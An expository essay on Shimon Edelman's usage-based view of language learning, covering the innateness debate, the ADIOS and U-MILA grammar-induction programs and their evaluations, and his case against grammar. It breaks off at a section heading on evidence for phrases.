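# Shimon Edelman on learning language from use: the ADIOS program, the case against grammar, and language models

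## The dispute over whether grammar is innate or learned

Shimon Edelman is a cognitive scientist who holds that people learn the structure of their language from experience, without an innate grammar. He trained as a computer scientist, worked through the 1990s mainly on how brains and machines recognise objects, and has been a professor of psychology at Cornell University since 1999. In 2005 he and three colleagues published ADIOS, a program that extracts grammar-like patterns from raw text. He later gave up the idea of grammar itself.

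Edelman's work is part of a dispute over where a speaker's knowledge of grammar comes from, which the linguist Noam Chomsky opened in the 1950s. The two camps agree on more than their polemics suggest. Both accept that a child isn't born knowing English and needs some mental equipment to learn it. Yang (2018), in *A Formalist Perspective on Language Acquisition*, describes acquisition as a process that combines a learner's experience with the learner's initial state, and neither camp would object much to that description. They disagree about whether the initial state includes knowledge specific to language or only general abilities such as memory and comparison.

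### Generative grammar and Universal Grammar

Speakers constantly produce and understand sentences they have never encountered before, so what they know cannot be a list of sentences. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky proposed that they know a generative grammar, a set of formal rules meant to produce all the well-formed sentences of a language and no others. A toy version for English might have a rule that builds a sentence from a noun phrase and a verb phrase ("the man" plus "knows the doctor") and a rule that lets a noun phrase include a relative clause ("the man who knows the doctor"). The verb phrase inside a relative clause may contain another noun phrase with its own relative clause, so a handful of rules can produce infinitely many sentences. The hard part is ensuring that the same rules never produce ill-formed strings such as "the man knows who doctor the".

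Edelman (2009), in *On look-ahead in language*, objects that the definition makes sense only if knowing a language comes down to telling good sentences from bad ones. On the rival, functionalist account, knowing a language means understanding what one hears well enough to reply to it or act on it. A narrower problem is that acceptability, how natural a sentence seems to speakers, comes in degrees. *An empirical generative framework for computational modeling of language acquisition* (Waterfall, Sandbank and colleagues, including Edelman, 2010) describes a revised aim, which is for a grammar to reproduce how probable each sentence is in the community that speaks the language.

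A generative grammar describes one language. Universal Grammar is the innate knowledge of language structure that Chomsky and his followers attribute to all humans, and it is supposed to explain why a child can learn whichever language the household speaks. In the version Chomsky set out in 1981, Universal Grammar includes a finite set of parameters, ideally with two values each, like switches. One switch would determine whether a verb comes before its object, as in English, or after it, as in Japanese. A child would then set switches instead of building a grammar from nothing. Thirty switches would allow about a billion (2^30) grammars, yet a single clear sentence might be enough to set any one switch.

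Clark and Lappin (2010), in *Unsupervised Learning and Grammar Induction*, give a reason to doubt that learners need the switch for verb-object order. Some statistical parsers, programs that assign a structure to each sentence, learn the right order without having such a parameter built in. This evidence is limited because those parsers trained on sentences whose structure people had marked by hand, and children don't get such markings from their parents.

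### The poverty of the stimulus

The best-known case for Universal Grammar is the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which holds that what children hear is too limited to teach them grammar, so part of it must be innate. Chomsky's standard example concerns yes/no questions. English speakers turn "The man is happy" into "Is the man happy?" by moving "is" to the front. A child who hears many such pairs could conclude that the rule is to move the first "is" in the sentence, or to move the "is" of the main clause. The two rules give the same result for short sentences like this one, but not for "The man who is tall is happy". Moving the first "is" gives "Is the man who tall is happy?", while moving the main-clause "is" gives "Is the man who is tall happy?"

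The first-"is" rule looks simpler, since a child could apply it by scanning the words from left to right. To apply the main-clause rule, the child has to know that sentences have parts and that "who is tall" sits inside one of them. Yet Chomsky argued that children do not go through a phase of asking the garbled question, and that they may arrive at the right rule without ever having heard a sentence that decides the matter. They cannot learn the rule from being corrected either, because they never make the mistake. So the preference for rules about phrases over rules about word order must come from the child.

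The premise about what children hear is open to doubt, and can be checked by counting the relevant sentences in recordings. But I would most question the last step of the argument, from "the child brings a preference" to "the child brings knowledge of grammar". As Clark and Lappin stress, all learning requires some bias, meaning a prior restriction on the hypotheses a learner will consider. The question example shows at most that children have such a bias. The bias could be specific to language or as general as a preference for compact descriptions, and the example is compatible with either.

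A mathematical result seemed to support the view that grammar is innate. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a learner who hears grammatical sentences one at a time and guesses a grammar after each. The learner succeeds if it settles on a correct grammar after finitely many errors, whatever order the sentences arrive in. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that includes all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

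The proof uses a malicious teacher, who repeats a few sentences of the infinite language until the learner concludes that they are the whole language. The learner must eventually conclude this, because that small language is also in the class. The teacher then adds one more sentence, waits for the learner to conclude that the language is one sentence larger, and repeats the process forever, so the learner never settles on a language. If nobody tells children which sentences are wrong, one might infer that they can learn a language only because the number of possible human languages is finite, which a finite set of parameters guarantees. Clark and Lappin attribute part of the parameter theory's appeal to this reasoning.

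They also think it is mistaken. Later proofs showed that a learner can identify some infinite classes of infinite languages even under Gold's rules, so the set of possible languages need not be finite for them to be learnable. The malicious teacher is also unrealistic, since children mostly hear sentences from adults who want them to understand, in an order that may well help them learn.

### Harris and the usage-based view

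Zellig Harris, who taught Chomsky, had a procedure for finding structure in a body of utterances without first assuming a grammar. The procedure is to line up the utterances, compare them, and group the words that occur in the same contexts. Edelman illustrates it with things one might tell a baby, such as "look at the kitty", "look at the nice kitty", "look at the fluffy kitty" and "look at the marmot". When these are aligned, "look at" recurs as a block. "Kitty" and "marmot" fill the same slot, so they go into one class, and "nice" and "fluffy" go into another. A learner can then produce "look at the fluffy marmot", which is not in the sample. If the learner treats each class as a unit and repeats the procedure, whole phrases begin to fill the slots.

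Usage-based linguists make the related claim that children learn linguistic structure from the utterances they hear and use, through general learning abilities. On this view, children accumulate constructions, which are learned patterns of words, often with open slots, that speakers use as units ("look at the ___"). They extend each construction by analogy with others. One objection is that analogy can explain anything unless the theory specifies which analogies children do not draw. *The Scope of Usage-Based Theory*, a review, accepts that supporters of the approach still have to specify this in more detail, and adds that children generalise over meaning as well as form.

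Substitution may offer another answer to Chomsky's question. Suppose a child knows the construction "Is ___ happy?" and has noticed that "the man who is tall" appears in the same places as "the man", as in "I saw ___" or "___ went home". The child can then form "Is the man who is tall happy?" by substitution, without having heard a question of that form or moving any words. Chomsky's side would reply that the child must first regard "the man who is tall" as a unit. That is fair, and a readiness to look for interchangeable units is a bias, though one that could be useful for much besides language.

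### Variation sets

If children do compare utterances in this way, it would help if the utterances worth comparing came close together, and they often do. Waterfall and colleagues give the example of a mother pushing dolls in a stroller with a fourteen-month-old child. The mother said "You got to push them to school", then "Push them", then "Push them to school", and then "Take them to school". Within a few seconds, the child could find out that "you got to" and "to school" can be left out, and that "take" can replace "push". Researchers call such a run of partly repeated sentences a variation set.

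How common variation sets are depends on the definition. Edelman reports that over 20% of the adults' utterances in eight collections of English recordings fall in variation sets if neighbouring utterances must share at least two words, and over 50% if one word is enough. If up to two unrelated sentences can come in between, the figures rise to over 40% and over 80%.

In *Detecting structured repetition in child-surrounding speech*, Lester, Moran and colleagues (2022) tested whether variation sets occur more often than chance would predict. Across a sample of languages chosen to be as different as possible, variation sets were generally no more frequent than in random baselines, and sometimes less frequent. This weakens the argument that high rates of variation sets show parents arranging their speech to teach, though a child can still learn from adjacent utterances that overlap by chance.

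Some evidence suggests that the overlap matters to children. Waterfall followed the children of twelve English-speaking families from fourteen to thirty months of age. The verbs and some of the sentence structures that parents used in variation sets at earlier visits predicted those that children produced later. This is a correlation, though, and talkative or attentive parents may differ in many other ways.

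Onnis, Waterfall and Edelman (2008), in *Learn locally, act globally*, ran two experiments on adults learning miniature artificial languages. As Waterfall and colleagues describe the design, one group heard a fifth of the sentences in variation sets, a proportion taken from real speech to children. The other group heard the same sentences, scrambled so that no two adjacent sentences shared a word. Participants then took a forced-choice test, on words in one experiment and on phrases in the other, and the group with variation sets did better both times. A learner who only tallied which words go together over the whole sample would have scored the same in either condition, so these adults must have learned something from comparing sentences that came close together.

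The adults' success shows that human learners can exploit local overlap, which makes the usage-based account of children more credible. It cannot show that a one-year-old does the same, because adults already have a language, a mature memory and a habit of looking for the trick in a laboratory task. Waterfall and colleagues themselves call the experiments "not directly comparable" to child language acquisition. The experiments also did not test anything as contentious as the rule for yes/no questions.

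In *Repetition Across Successive Sentences Facilitates Young Children's Word Learning*, Schwab and Lew-Williams (2016) taught forty two-year-olds the names of three unfamiliar objects. Each child heard every name six times, either in blocks of three successive sentences or spread out among sentences about the other objects. When then shown two objects on a screen, children who had heard the blocks looked at the right one 59% of the time, and the others 51%, which is about chance. The two groups had paid about equal attention during teaching. When the researchers split the children by age, only the ten older children in the block group had learned the words. So the order of sentences affects how two-year-olds, at least the older ones, learn the names of things. It is still unknown whether the effect extends to grammar at that age.

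### Scoring a learner

Experiments like these test which cues people use. Another approach to the dispute is grammar induction, in which researchers give a program only text and see how much grammar it can recover, which requires a way to score the result.

Waterfall and colleagues use two measures, precision and recall, and apply them to whole sentences. Precision is the share of a learner's output that is correct. If a program generates 100 new sentences and native speakers accept 60 of them, its precision is 0.6. Recall is the share of correct sentences that the learner accepts. If the program is given 200 good sentences that were not in its training text and accepts 90, its recall is 0.45. Neither measure is enough alone, because a grammar that accepts every string of words has perfect recall, and one that only repeats a few sentences known to be good has perfect precision.

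Perplexity suits learners that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no judgments, as today's language models do. It measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, and lower is better. The calculation multiplies together the inverses of the probabilities that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then takes the Nth root, where N is the number of words. If a text has four words and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the inverses multiply to 2 × 4 × 8 × 4 = 256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

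None of these scores measures how the learner analyses a sentence. "John is eager to please" and "John is easy to please", a pair that Chomsky made famous, differ by only one word, but John does the pleasing in the first and somebody pleases him in the second. A program could produce both sentences, and rate both as likely, without representing this difference. Linguists who care about it score a learner on whether it assigns sentences the right hidden structure.

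Clark and Lappin describe the usual scoring method, which also uses measures called precision and recall but counts brackets, the groups of words that form phrases. A standard analysis of "look at the kitty" has three brackets: "the kitty", "at the kitty" and the whole sentence. A learner that stored "look at" as a unit, as in Edelman's illustration, might instead propose "look at", "the kitty" and the whole sentence. Two of its three brackets match the standard three, so it scores 2/3 on both measures, even if every sentence it produces is flawless. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how much one trusts the linguists' standard analysis.

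Waterfall and colleagues acknowledge that a grammar could get good scores of either kind and still rely on structures that have no counterpart in the brain. This matters less than one might expect for the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which is about what cannot be learned from the input. A program that learned the disputed rules from the kind of speech children hear, with no knowledge of grammar built in, would count against the argument even if children learn them differently.

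## Computer programs that learn patterns from raw text

ADIOS, short for "automatic distillation of structure", turns Harris's method of aligning and comparing utterances into a computer program. Its input is plain text, with no labels for nouns or verbs and no marks to show where phrases begin. In *Unsupervised learning of natural languages*, Solan, Horn and colleagues (2005) describe the program as a way to find structure in any kind of sequence, and they ran it on proteins as well as on English and Chinese. Sentences overlap all the time, often by accident, and Harris's method does not settle which overlaps a learner should store. Much of the ADIOS algorithm is devoted to deciding this.

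### How ADIOS finds a pattern

ADIOS first builds a graph, or network, in which each different word of the text is a point. Each sentence is a path from a point marked "begin" to a point marked "end". The paths of "She saw a film today" and "We saw a film yesterday" share the points "saw", "a" and "film", then separate. When many sentences share a stretch, their paths form a bundle. ADIOS takes the sentences one at a time and counts how many other paths join and leave each sentence's path.

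To find where a bundle ends, it computes a rightward probability at each word. Suppose the search starts at word i and has reached word j, and let l(i; j) be the number of paths that run through the whole stretch from i to j. Then

PR(i; j) = l(i; j) / l(i; j − 1)

This is the share of paths that go on to word j, out of those that have followed the stretch as far as the word before it. The share tends to be high inside a bundle and to fall where the paths scatter. ADIOS measures the fall with a decrease ratio:

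DR(i; j) = PR(i; j) / PR(i; j − 1)

If this ratio is below a fixed cutoff, the pattern may have ended at the previous word. In most of the language experiments the cutoff was 0.6.

In an example with invented counts, 100 paths pass through "saw". Of these, 80 continue to "a", 60 of those to "film", 54 of those to "today", and 6 of those to "at".

| Stretch | Paths | Rightward probability | Decrease ratio |
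|---|---|---|---|
| saw | 100 | | |
| saw a | 80 | 0.80 | |
| saw a film | 60 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| saw a film today | 54 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| saw a film today at | 6 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The probability dips only slightly at "film", not nearly enough to reach the cutoff. It falls to about an eighth of its previous value at the word "at", so the pattern ends at "today". A leftward pass then finds the start by computing the same ratios backwards from "today". If the word before "saw" is sometimes "she", sometimes "we" and sometimes a name, the paths diverge there, and the pattern is "saw a film today".

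Small counts can produce a sharp drop by chance, so ADIOS also tests how likely the observed count would be if the probability had fallen only as far as the cutoff. In the example, that would be a share of 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.54, or about 29 of the 54 paths. A count of 6 would then be extremely unlikely, so the drop passes the test. With only three or four paths, a similar drop might well fail. The program tries every starting word on the path and keeps the stretch with the most significant drops at its two ends.

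For *Unsupervised Learning of Natural Languages*, a doctoral thesis about the program, Solan (2006) removed all the spaces from *Alice in Wonderland* and ran the test on the letters. All 397 paths that run through "alic" go on to "e", a share of 1. Only 48 of those go on to "w", as in "Alice was", a share of 0.12. The test therefore ends the name at "e", even though "alicew" is a fairly common string. The method also made mistakes, such as fusing "her sister" and "to the" into single words.

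Once ADIOS has a pattern, it adds the pattern to the graph as a new point and reroutes the paths through it. To generalise, it then slides a window of a few words along each path, leaves one position open, and gathers all the paths that match at the other positions. If the text has "took the chair to", "took the table to" and "took the bed to", then "chair", "table" and "bed" fill the same slot. ADIOS repeats its test on the gathered paths as a group. If the sequence passes, the three words become an equivalence class, and the whole sequence with its slot becomes a pattern. Patterns and classes can then be parts of larger patterns, and the program repeats the process until it finds no new patterns.

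Rerouting also shrinks a long stretch of words to one point, so the words on either side become neighbours and a later round can detect a dependency between them. In one of the artificial languages that Solan and his colleagues made up, a sentence that ended in "doesn't she?" had to begin with Beth, Cindy or Pam. ADIOS learned this while still allowing Jim and George elsewhere in the same sentence, because an equivalence class holds only inside its own pattern. "Jim" can therefore replace "Beth" in one place and not in another. A grammar with a single class of names for the whole language would need an extra rule.

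The finished patterns translate directly into rewriting rules, which makes the result a grammar. Edelman later counted this against the program. A single pattern from the same artificial language yields 896 sentences, only eight of which were in the training text. One of the new sentences is "that George is eager to read disturbs Joe". But a pattern cannot contain itself, so the program as published cannot represent phrases nested without limit.

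ADIOS has no built-in knowledge of grammar, but it has biases, and Solan and colleagues accept that every learner needs them. The program assumes that sequences overlap, that units nest inside larger units, and that things found in the same slot are interchangeable. These assumptions don't look specific to language. When the researchers ran the program on the amino-acid sequences of 6,751 enzymes, the patterns it found classified the enzymes by function about as well as an existing system that used physical properties such as charge.

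### Artificial languages and air-travel requests

Experimenters know the true grammar of an artificial language, so they can score a learner exactly. After learning from 2,000 sentences generated by a grammar of 7 rules and 29 words, ADIOS reached 100% precision (the share of its output that is correct) and 99% recall (the share of correct unseen sentences that it accepts). It needed 28 patterns and 9 equivalence classes. An earlier program, EMILE, had produced between 3,000 and 4,000 rules on the same task.

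A grammar of 4,592 rules for air-travel requests was much harder to learn. ADIOS never undoes a stored pattern, so what it learns depends on the order of the sentences. To compensate, the researchers trained up to 150 copies on differently shuffled versions of the text. With 120,000 sentences and a window of five words, recall was 100% and precision 64%. A window of six words gave 60% recall and 82% precision, and one of seven gave 23% and 97%. These figures somewhat overstate the program's performance, because a sentence counted towards recall if any one of the copies accepted it, while precision was averaged over the copies, so it's possible that no single learned grammar had both scores.

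The main test on real language used ATIS-2, a collection of spoken requests to an air-travel information system. Solan and his colleagues trained ADIOS on 12,700 sentences and held back 343 for testing. Recall was 40%, again with 150 copies. To measure precision, eight people judged a mixture of generated and real sentences without being told which was which. They accepted about 70% of the program's sentences (67% in Solan's more exact figure) and 70% of the real ones, so the program could hardly have done much better on this measure.

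ADIOS had a perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, of 11.5. Models that predict each word from the two before it had reached about 14. The comparison is rather loose, because the figures for those models came from earlier publications, while Solan measured ADIOS on 400 utterances set aside for testing. Still, it suggests that the patterns ADIOS learned contain information that three-word statistics miss.

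It is unclear how far this result applies to English in general. ATIS-2 has only about 1,300 different words, and people who ask a computer about flights often repeat the same formulas. ADIOS does well with that kind of repetition. Its new sentences included "what kind of food would be served" and "how many flights does continental have".

Solan also trained an earlier version of the program on 300,000 sentences that parents had spoken to young children, and gave it a multiple-choice test for Swedish students of English. Each of the 100 questions had a gap and three words to choose from. The 2005 paper mentions good performance on such tests, and the thesis reports a score of about 60%, close to the students' average. But that score counts only the 57% of questions to which ADIOS gave a definite answer. If it had guessed the rest, its expected score would have been about 47%, well above the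 33% expected from pure guessing but well below the students' average.

The researchers themselves call ADIOS "clearly incomplete" as a model of how people acquire language, because it leaves out conceptual knowledge and grounding, the connection between what people say and events in the world. From suitable examples, ADIOS learned a difference in where "easy" and "eager" can occur, allowing "to please is easy" and excluding "to please is eager". But its graph doesn't represent who does the pleasing in "easy to please" and "eager to please".

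Information from outside the text would probably help the program learn form as well as meaning. In one experiment with 200 training sentences, Solan gave the program the correct equivalence classes in advance, as a stand-in for what a child might know about the world. Its F-score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.81 to 0.89.

### Cramer's test on longer sentences

In *Limitations of Current Grammar Induction Algorithms*, Cramer (2007) objected that collections like ATIS are too easy. Their sentences average seven or eight words and rarely nest one clause deep inside another. Cramer ran ADIOS and two similar programs on about 7,000 Dutch sentences averaging about 20 words, and scored them by comparing their brackets with those in trees that a parser had produced and people had corrected.

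ADIOS did far worse than a procedure that split each sentence at random points, with an F-score of 0.9% against 14.0%. It proposed about 11,000 brackets, of which 319 were right (a precision of 2.8%), and the trees contained some 63,000 (a recall of 0.5%). The best of the three programs, the much simpler Alignment-Based Learning, reached an F-score of only 14.9%.

One reply, which Cramer also makes, is that the corpus was too small. In 7,000 long and varied sentences, few sequences recur often enough to pass a significance test. This explains why ADIOS proposed only one or two brackets per sentence better than it explains why those few were so inaccurate. A cautious learner with little evidence should propose few brackets, but they should be at least as accurate as random ones, which were right 11.7% of the time. When Cramer replaced the words with hand-corrected word classes, so that the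 same sequences recurred more often, the precision of ADIOS rose, but only to 11.0%, about the level of chance. The lack of data therefore seems to have caused some of the errors as well.

Another reply is that matching hand-drawn trees was not the goal of ADIOS. Solan had already argued that such trees reflect their designers' ideas about language, which linguists dispute, and that a learner who accepts and produces the right sentences has succeeded for all practical purposes. This reply explains the low precision better, because a program that stores "look at" as a unit will disagree with the trees systematically, while random brackets will sometimes match them by chance.

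But the reply only removes a piece of evidence against ADIOS without supplying any in its favour. Cramer also inspected the output by eye and found no sign of meaningful structure, but did not ask Dutch speakers to judge sentences the program had generated. The good results for ADIOS on real text thus come mostly from a narrow kind of English, and it would be a mistake to extend them to language in general.

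### U-MILA: learning one word at a time

Cramer concluded that future programs should learn incrementally, from each sentence as it arrives. ADIOS needs the whole text in advance and goes over it many times, which no child can do. *Learning a generative probabilistic grammar of experience* (Kolodny, Lotem and Edelman, 2013) presents a successor that avoids this, called U-MILA ("unsupervised memory-based incremental language acquisition").

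U-MILA also stores what it learns as a graph, but it reads one word at a time. Each new word enters a short-term memory, where older words fade and drop out, typically after 50 to 300 words. The program then looks for new units in two ways. If a sequence repeats within the short-term memory, U-MILA may store it as a unit, and is more likely to do so if the two occurrences were close together. It also joins two units when one follows the other more often than their separate frequencies would predict. This second method uses all the text the program has read, so it can find common combinations whose occurrences are far apart.

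U-MILA can form units with slots, such as "the ___ boy" from "the big boy" and "the nice boy", with "big" and "nice" as fillers. It calculates how similar two units are from the contexts they appear in, rather than sorting them into fixed equivalence classes, and sometimes substitutes one for another when it produces a sentence. If it has seen "John went to school" and "Dan ran to school", and treats "went" and "ran" as similar, it can produce "John ran to school". After training on speech to a child, the words it rated most similar to "bunny" were "rabbit", "boy", "elephant", "dolly" and "doll". All the links in its graph weaken slowly unless new input reinforces them, so early mistakes can fade, whereas ADIOS cannot undo its own.

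Kolodny and colleagues ran 17 experiments with U-MILA. For the most general experiments, they trained it on 15,000 utterances (81,370 words) that adults had addressed to a child. U-MILA's perplexity on 100 further utterances was 40.07, much worse than the 22.43 of a standard three-word model trained on the same text. But six judges preferred U-MILA's sentences. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave real utterances an average of 6.7, U-MILA's sentences 6.22 and the three-word model's 4.2. When the researchers adjusted the three-word model to have the same perplexity as U-MILA, its sentences still scored lower, at 5.41 compared with 5.87.

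The two measures favor different models because they test different abilities. The three-word model spreads its probabilities well over what might come next, but the sentences it generates are chains of short fragments and can easily become incoherent. U-MILA reuses longer stretches of recorded speech, which helps it produce natural sentences, though some of that naturalness comes from the adults in the recordings. When the researchers made U-MILA substitute similar units more freely, its perplexity improved to 34, but the quality of its sentences fell.

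Ten of the experiments tested whether U-MILA could find words in a stream of syllables or letters, as infants and adults can after brief exposure. It distinguished words from non-words in all ten, but its results did not always match people's. People find the task harder when there are more words to learn, and U-MILA showed this effect only under some settings. People also find it harder to recognise a small unit once they have absorbed it into a larger one, whereas U-MILA retained both. Its designers defend this by arguing that learning "deadline" should not make anyone forget "dead".

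In another experiment, the program learned a rule more easily than people do. The psychologist Rebecca Gómez had taught people three-word nonsense sentences in which the first word determined the last, as "pel" goes with "rud" in "pel wadim rud". They learned the rule reliably only when the middle word came from a large set of 24, whereas U-MILA learned it with sets of any size. Kolodny and colleagues suggest that people attend to neighbouring words first and look further only when that fails, while their program always does both.

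U-MILA reproduced the effect of variation sets, which are runs of neighbouring sentences that partly repeat one another. The researchers trained 100 copies on the artificial language that Onnis and colleagues had used with adults. Like the adults, the copies distinguished words from non-words better when a fifth of the sentences came in variation sets. The advantage vanished when the researchers made the model's short-term memory fade more slowly. This supports the idea that the benefit comes from comparing sentences within a short span, and it suggests why a limited memory might not handicap a learner.

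### Questions and islands

Two experiments bear directly on the claim that children need innate grammar. One used Chomsky's yes/no questions. Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen had collected pairs such as "Is the man who is hungry ordering dinner?" and "Is the man who hungry is ordering dinner?" Kolodny and colleagues trained U-MILA on 10,080 sentences that nine mothers had spoken to children under two, none of which were questions of the disputed kind. The program assigned the correct question a higher probability in 89 of 95 pairs.

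This result is a weaker answer to Chomsky than it appears, because Reali and Christiansen had already got 96 out of 100 right with a model that used only two- and three-word sequences. The wrong question contains "who hungry", a pair that hardly ever occurs, so a learner can reject it without knowing that "who is hungry" is a phrase. The result therefore shows that ordinary speech to children contains indirect evidence about which question is right, but not that U-MILA has learned how to form such questions. Kolodny and colleagues acknowledge that the significance of the test is disputed, and say that learning-based accounts must reproduce a wide range of such phenomena before they can defeat the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

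Their other test was of that harder kind. English speakers accept "What did the detective hear that Lily forgot?" but not "What did the detective hear the statement that Lily forgot?" Linguists call a structure like "the statement that Lily forgot the necklace" an island, because a question word outside it cannot stand for something inside it. People rate a question somewhat lower if "what" is far from the gap it fills, and somewhat lower if the sentence contains an island. When the gap is inside the island, their ratings drop by more than these two effects combined.

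U-MILA showed no such extra drop for any of the four types of island tested, or even a consistent tendency toward one. Its probabilities also shifted considerably when the researchers replaced "Nancy" with "she", which should make no difference to an island. They attribute the missing island effect to this noise and the small training text, and expect a larger text to help. They may be right, since children hear at least a hundred times as many words as U-MILA did. As encouragement, they cite a program by Lisa Pearl and Jon Sprouse that did reproduce the effect. But that program learned from sentences already divided into phrases, so it doesn't show whether a learner could discover islands from the words alone.

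## Edelman's argument against grammar itself

Edelman doubted linguists' grammars before he published a program that learned its own grammar. In *How seriously should we take Minimalist syntax?*, a 2003 letter to a cognitive science journal, he and the psychologist Morten Christiansen complained that the Minimalist Program, then the current version of Chomsky's theory, lacked empirical support. In the Minimalist Program, a single operation called Merge combines words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. A phrase can also move, leaving a silent trace in its original position. In "What did Lisa buy the child?", for instance, "what" starts out after "child" and leaves a trace there when it moves to the front. Because traces are silent, any evidence that speakers represent them has to be indirect.

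Phillips and Lasnik (2003), in *Linguistics and empirical evidence*, replied that researchers had been turning the assumptions of generative linguistics into testable hypotheses for decades, "whether in labs or with notebooks". They cited experiments on whether a moved phrase becomes active again in a listener's memory at the point where its trace should be. These experiments answer the charge that nobody can test the theory. But a listener has to connect "what" with "buy" to understand the question, whether or not there is a trace. Phillips and Lasnik also cited a 1991 paper by Martin Pickering and Guy Barry that explained sentence processing without traces.

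Phillips later became more guarded about what experiments can do. In *Theories All the Way Down*, Phillips, Gaston and colleagues (2021) write that hopes of settling difficult theoretical questions by experiment "are rarely realized". They blame unrealistic expectations and think experiments are more useful for raising questions that syntacticians had not thought of.

Edelman's position hardened too. At a 2016 conference on usage-based linguistics in Tel Aviv, he argued against the whole idea of grammar. *Verbal behavior without syntactic structures* (Edelman, 2019) sets out the argument in full.

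### Three shared assumptions

Edelman thinks nearly all linguists accept what he calls the grammar dogma. They assume that people produce and understand language in units of sentences, that some sentences are well formed and others are not, and that a grammar generates the well-formed ones. He includes functionalists, who explain language by its use in communication, including the usage-based linguists who reject Universal Grammar.

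This charge is surprising because functionalists and Chomsky's followers disagree even about what language is for. Chomsky's side holds that its main purpose is to structure thought. Edelman argues that the disagreement is shallow, because Chomsky's side treats a thought as a well-formed sentence with a meaning attached, and functionalists treat a message the same way. His example is an analysis of "What did Lisa buy the child?" by Adele Goldberg, who works on constructions. Besides the six words, the analysis contains five abstract constructions, including "noun phrase", "verb phrase" and "question", which any generative linguist would recognise.

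The charge fits some functionalists better than others. A construction such as "look at the ___" is smaller than a sentence, and studying constructions does not require a sharp line between good and bad sentences. Edelman himself replaced that line with probabilities in his earlier work with Waterfall. He now considers this inadequate, because a model that gives every sentence a fixed probability still works sentence by sentence and leaves out who is talking to whom, and about what.

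Edelman thinks linguists have misidentified their problem, as he believes vision researchers once did. Many vision researchers followed David Marr in assuming that the task of vision is to reconstruct the three-dimensional layout of a scene. On Edelman's account, this approach was unproductive, and the field moved on to learning whatever representations a particular task requires. If linguists have made a similar mistake, a better method of finding grammars would not help them. The parallel shows only that a whole field can make such a mistake, so his argument depends on the evidence about language.

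### Incomplete grammars and graded judgments

Edelman's simplest evidence is that no linguist has written a grammar that covers even a sizeable part of any language. He grants in a footnote that grammars may be good at parsing existing sentences, but says they are typically very bad at generating new ones. This concession is significant because a grammar that parses well must contain real information about how sentences are built. But it doesn't vindicate Chomsky's original definition, because a parser can work well with rules that also allow plenty of nonsense.

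He also objects to how much hidden structure linguists propose. One Minimalist analysis of the four words "A picture I like" is a tree with 30 nodes, the points where branches meet or end. Edelman cites Laplace's maxim that the evidence for a claim should be proportional to its strangeness, and he finds these trees very strange. Minimalists accept large trees because the silent elements in them make the analyses of very different languages more alike. That is a good reason to use such trees to compare languages, but it isn't evidence that English speakers build them when they hear the phrase.

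Edelman also complains that linguists keep abandoning their theories or changing them beyond recognition. In *Rejecting a pessimistic assessment and instrumentalist prescription for linguistic theory*, Stabler (2025) answers a similar complaint from another linguist by arguing that generative linguists agree on much more than their recent disputes suggest. If so, the theory is more stable than it appears to outsiders. But linguists could agree on which formal rules describe a language and still be wrong that speakers use them.

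The argument from acceptability concerns judgments about which sentences are acceptable. Linguists rely heavily on these judgments as evidence, as Gross explains in *Linguistic Judgments As Evidence*. For example, "There are three green books on the table" is judged acceptable, and "There are green three books on the table" is not. Psychologists have long known that such judgments come in degrees and vary with context. Edelman concludes that a theory that sorts sentences into well-formed and ill-formed misdescribes what speakers know.

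Chomsky's defence since 1965 has been to distinguish competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, how they use that knowledge with limited memory and attention. Few people would accept "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", yet it is built in the same way as "The mouse the cat bit died", with one more clause inside. A linguist can say that the grammar allows both and that memory fails on the longer one. Similarly, people could give graded ratings even if their grammar only sorts sentences into well-formed and ill-formed, because well-formed sentences differ in how hard they are to process.

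Edelman replies that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, since nobody can observe competence directly and a linguist can blame any awkward result on performance. The objection is fair if linguists never say how competence and performance are connected. But many of them accept the competence hypothesis, that people use their grammar while listening, which has implications for what happens in the brain.

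### Minimalist trees and brain activity

In *Abstract linguistic structure correlates with temporal activity during naturalistic comprehension* (2016), Brennan, Stabler and colleagues tested the hypothesis by scanning people as they listened to the first chapter of *Alice in Wonderland*. They analysed data from 26 listeners and six brain regions, and compared three ways of predicting brain activity at each word. The simplest calculated how unexpected each word or word class was, given only the one or two before it. Another used an ordinary phrase-structure grammar, without movement or traces. The most abstract used Minimalist trees and counted the nodes between one word and the next. In "I wonder how many miles I have fallen by this time", 18 nodes come between "fallen" and "by".

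Edelman points out that the word-sequence and phrase-structure predictors had larger coefficients in the statistical analysis than the Minimalist ones, so brain activity changed more with them. He calls the Minimalist account "overshadowed" by a primitive one. Brennan and his colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They added the predictors one at a time, from the simplest to the most abstract, and found that Minimalist node counts still improved the predictions in the front and back of the left temporal lobe.

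The researchers have the stronger argument on this point. If listeners both anticipate the next word and build a structure, both kinds of predictor should work, even if one has a larger effect. Their procedure also put the Minimalist trees at a disadvantage by attributing anything the predictors had in common to the simpler models.

The effect was not robust, however. Minimalist node counts added nothing in the other four regions, including Broca's area, which many researchers associate with grammar. In a separate whole-brain analysis, neither the Minimalist nor the phrase-structure predictor had a reliable effect, although that analysis was less able to detect subtle differences. The researchers also tried only one Minimalist grammar, so they could not say whether it matched the brain better than other grammars of similar power.

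Edelman accepts that the node counts seemed to contribute something, but suspects that another process was "masquerading" as syntax. Meaning is an obvious candidate, since longer and more complex phrases often describe more specific things. Pylkkänen (2019), in *The neural basis of combinatory syntax and semantics*, reviews experiments on phrases as short as two words and concludes that the front of the left temporal lobe appears to compute meaning, not syntactic structure. This would explain one of the two effects. Li, Brennan and colleagues (2016) note in *Temporal Lobes as Combinatory Engines for both Form and Meaning* that researchers have linked activity in the region at the back to both form and meaning. Neither effect is therefore clear evidence of Minimalist syntax.

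The way neuroscientists study syntax may help explain why such evidence is scarce. *Brains and syntax*, a post on a blog for generative linguists, complains that most of them look for "syntactic processing" in the brain without defining it (*brains and syntax*, 2016). If so, most of their experiments could not have confirmed or refuted any particular grammar.

### Evidence for phrases

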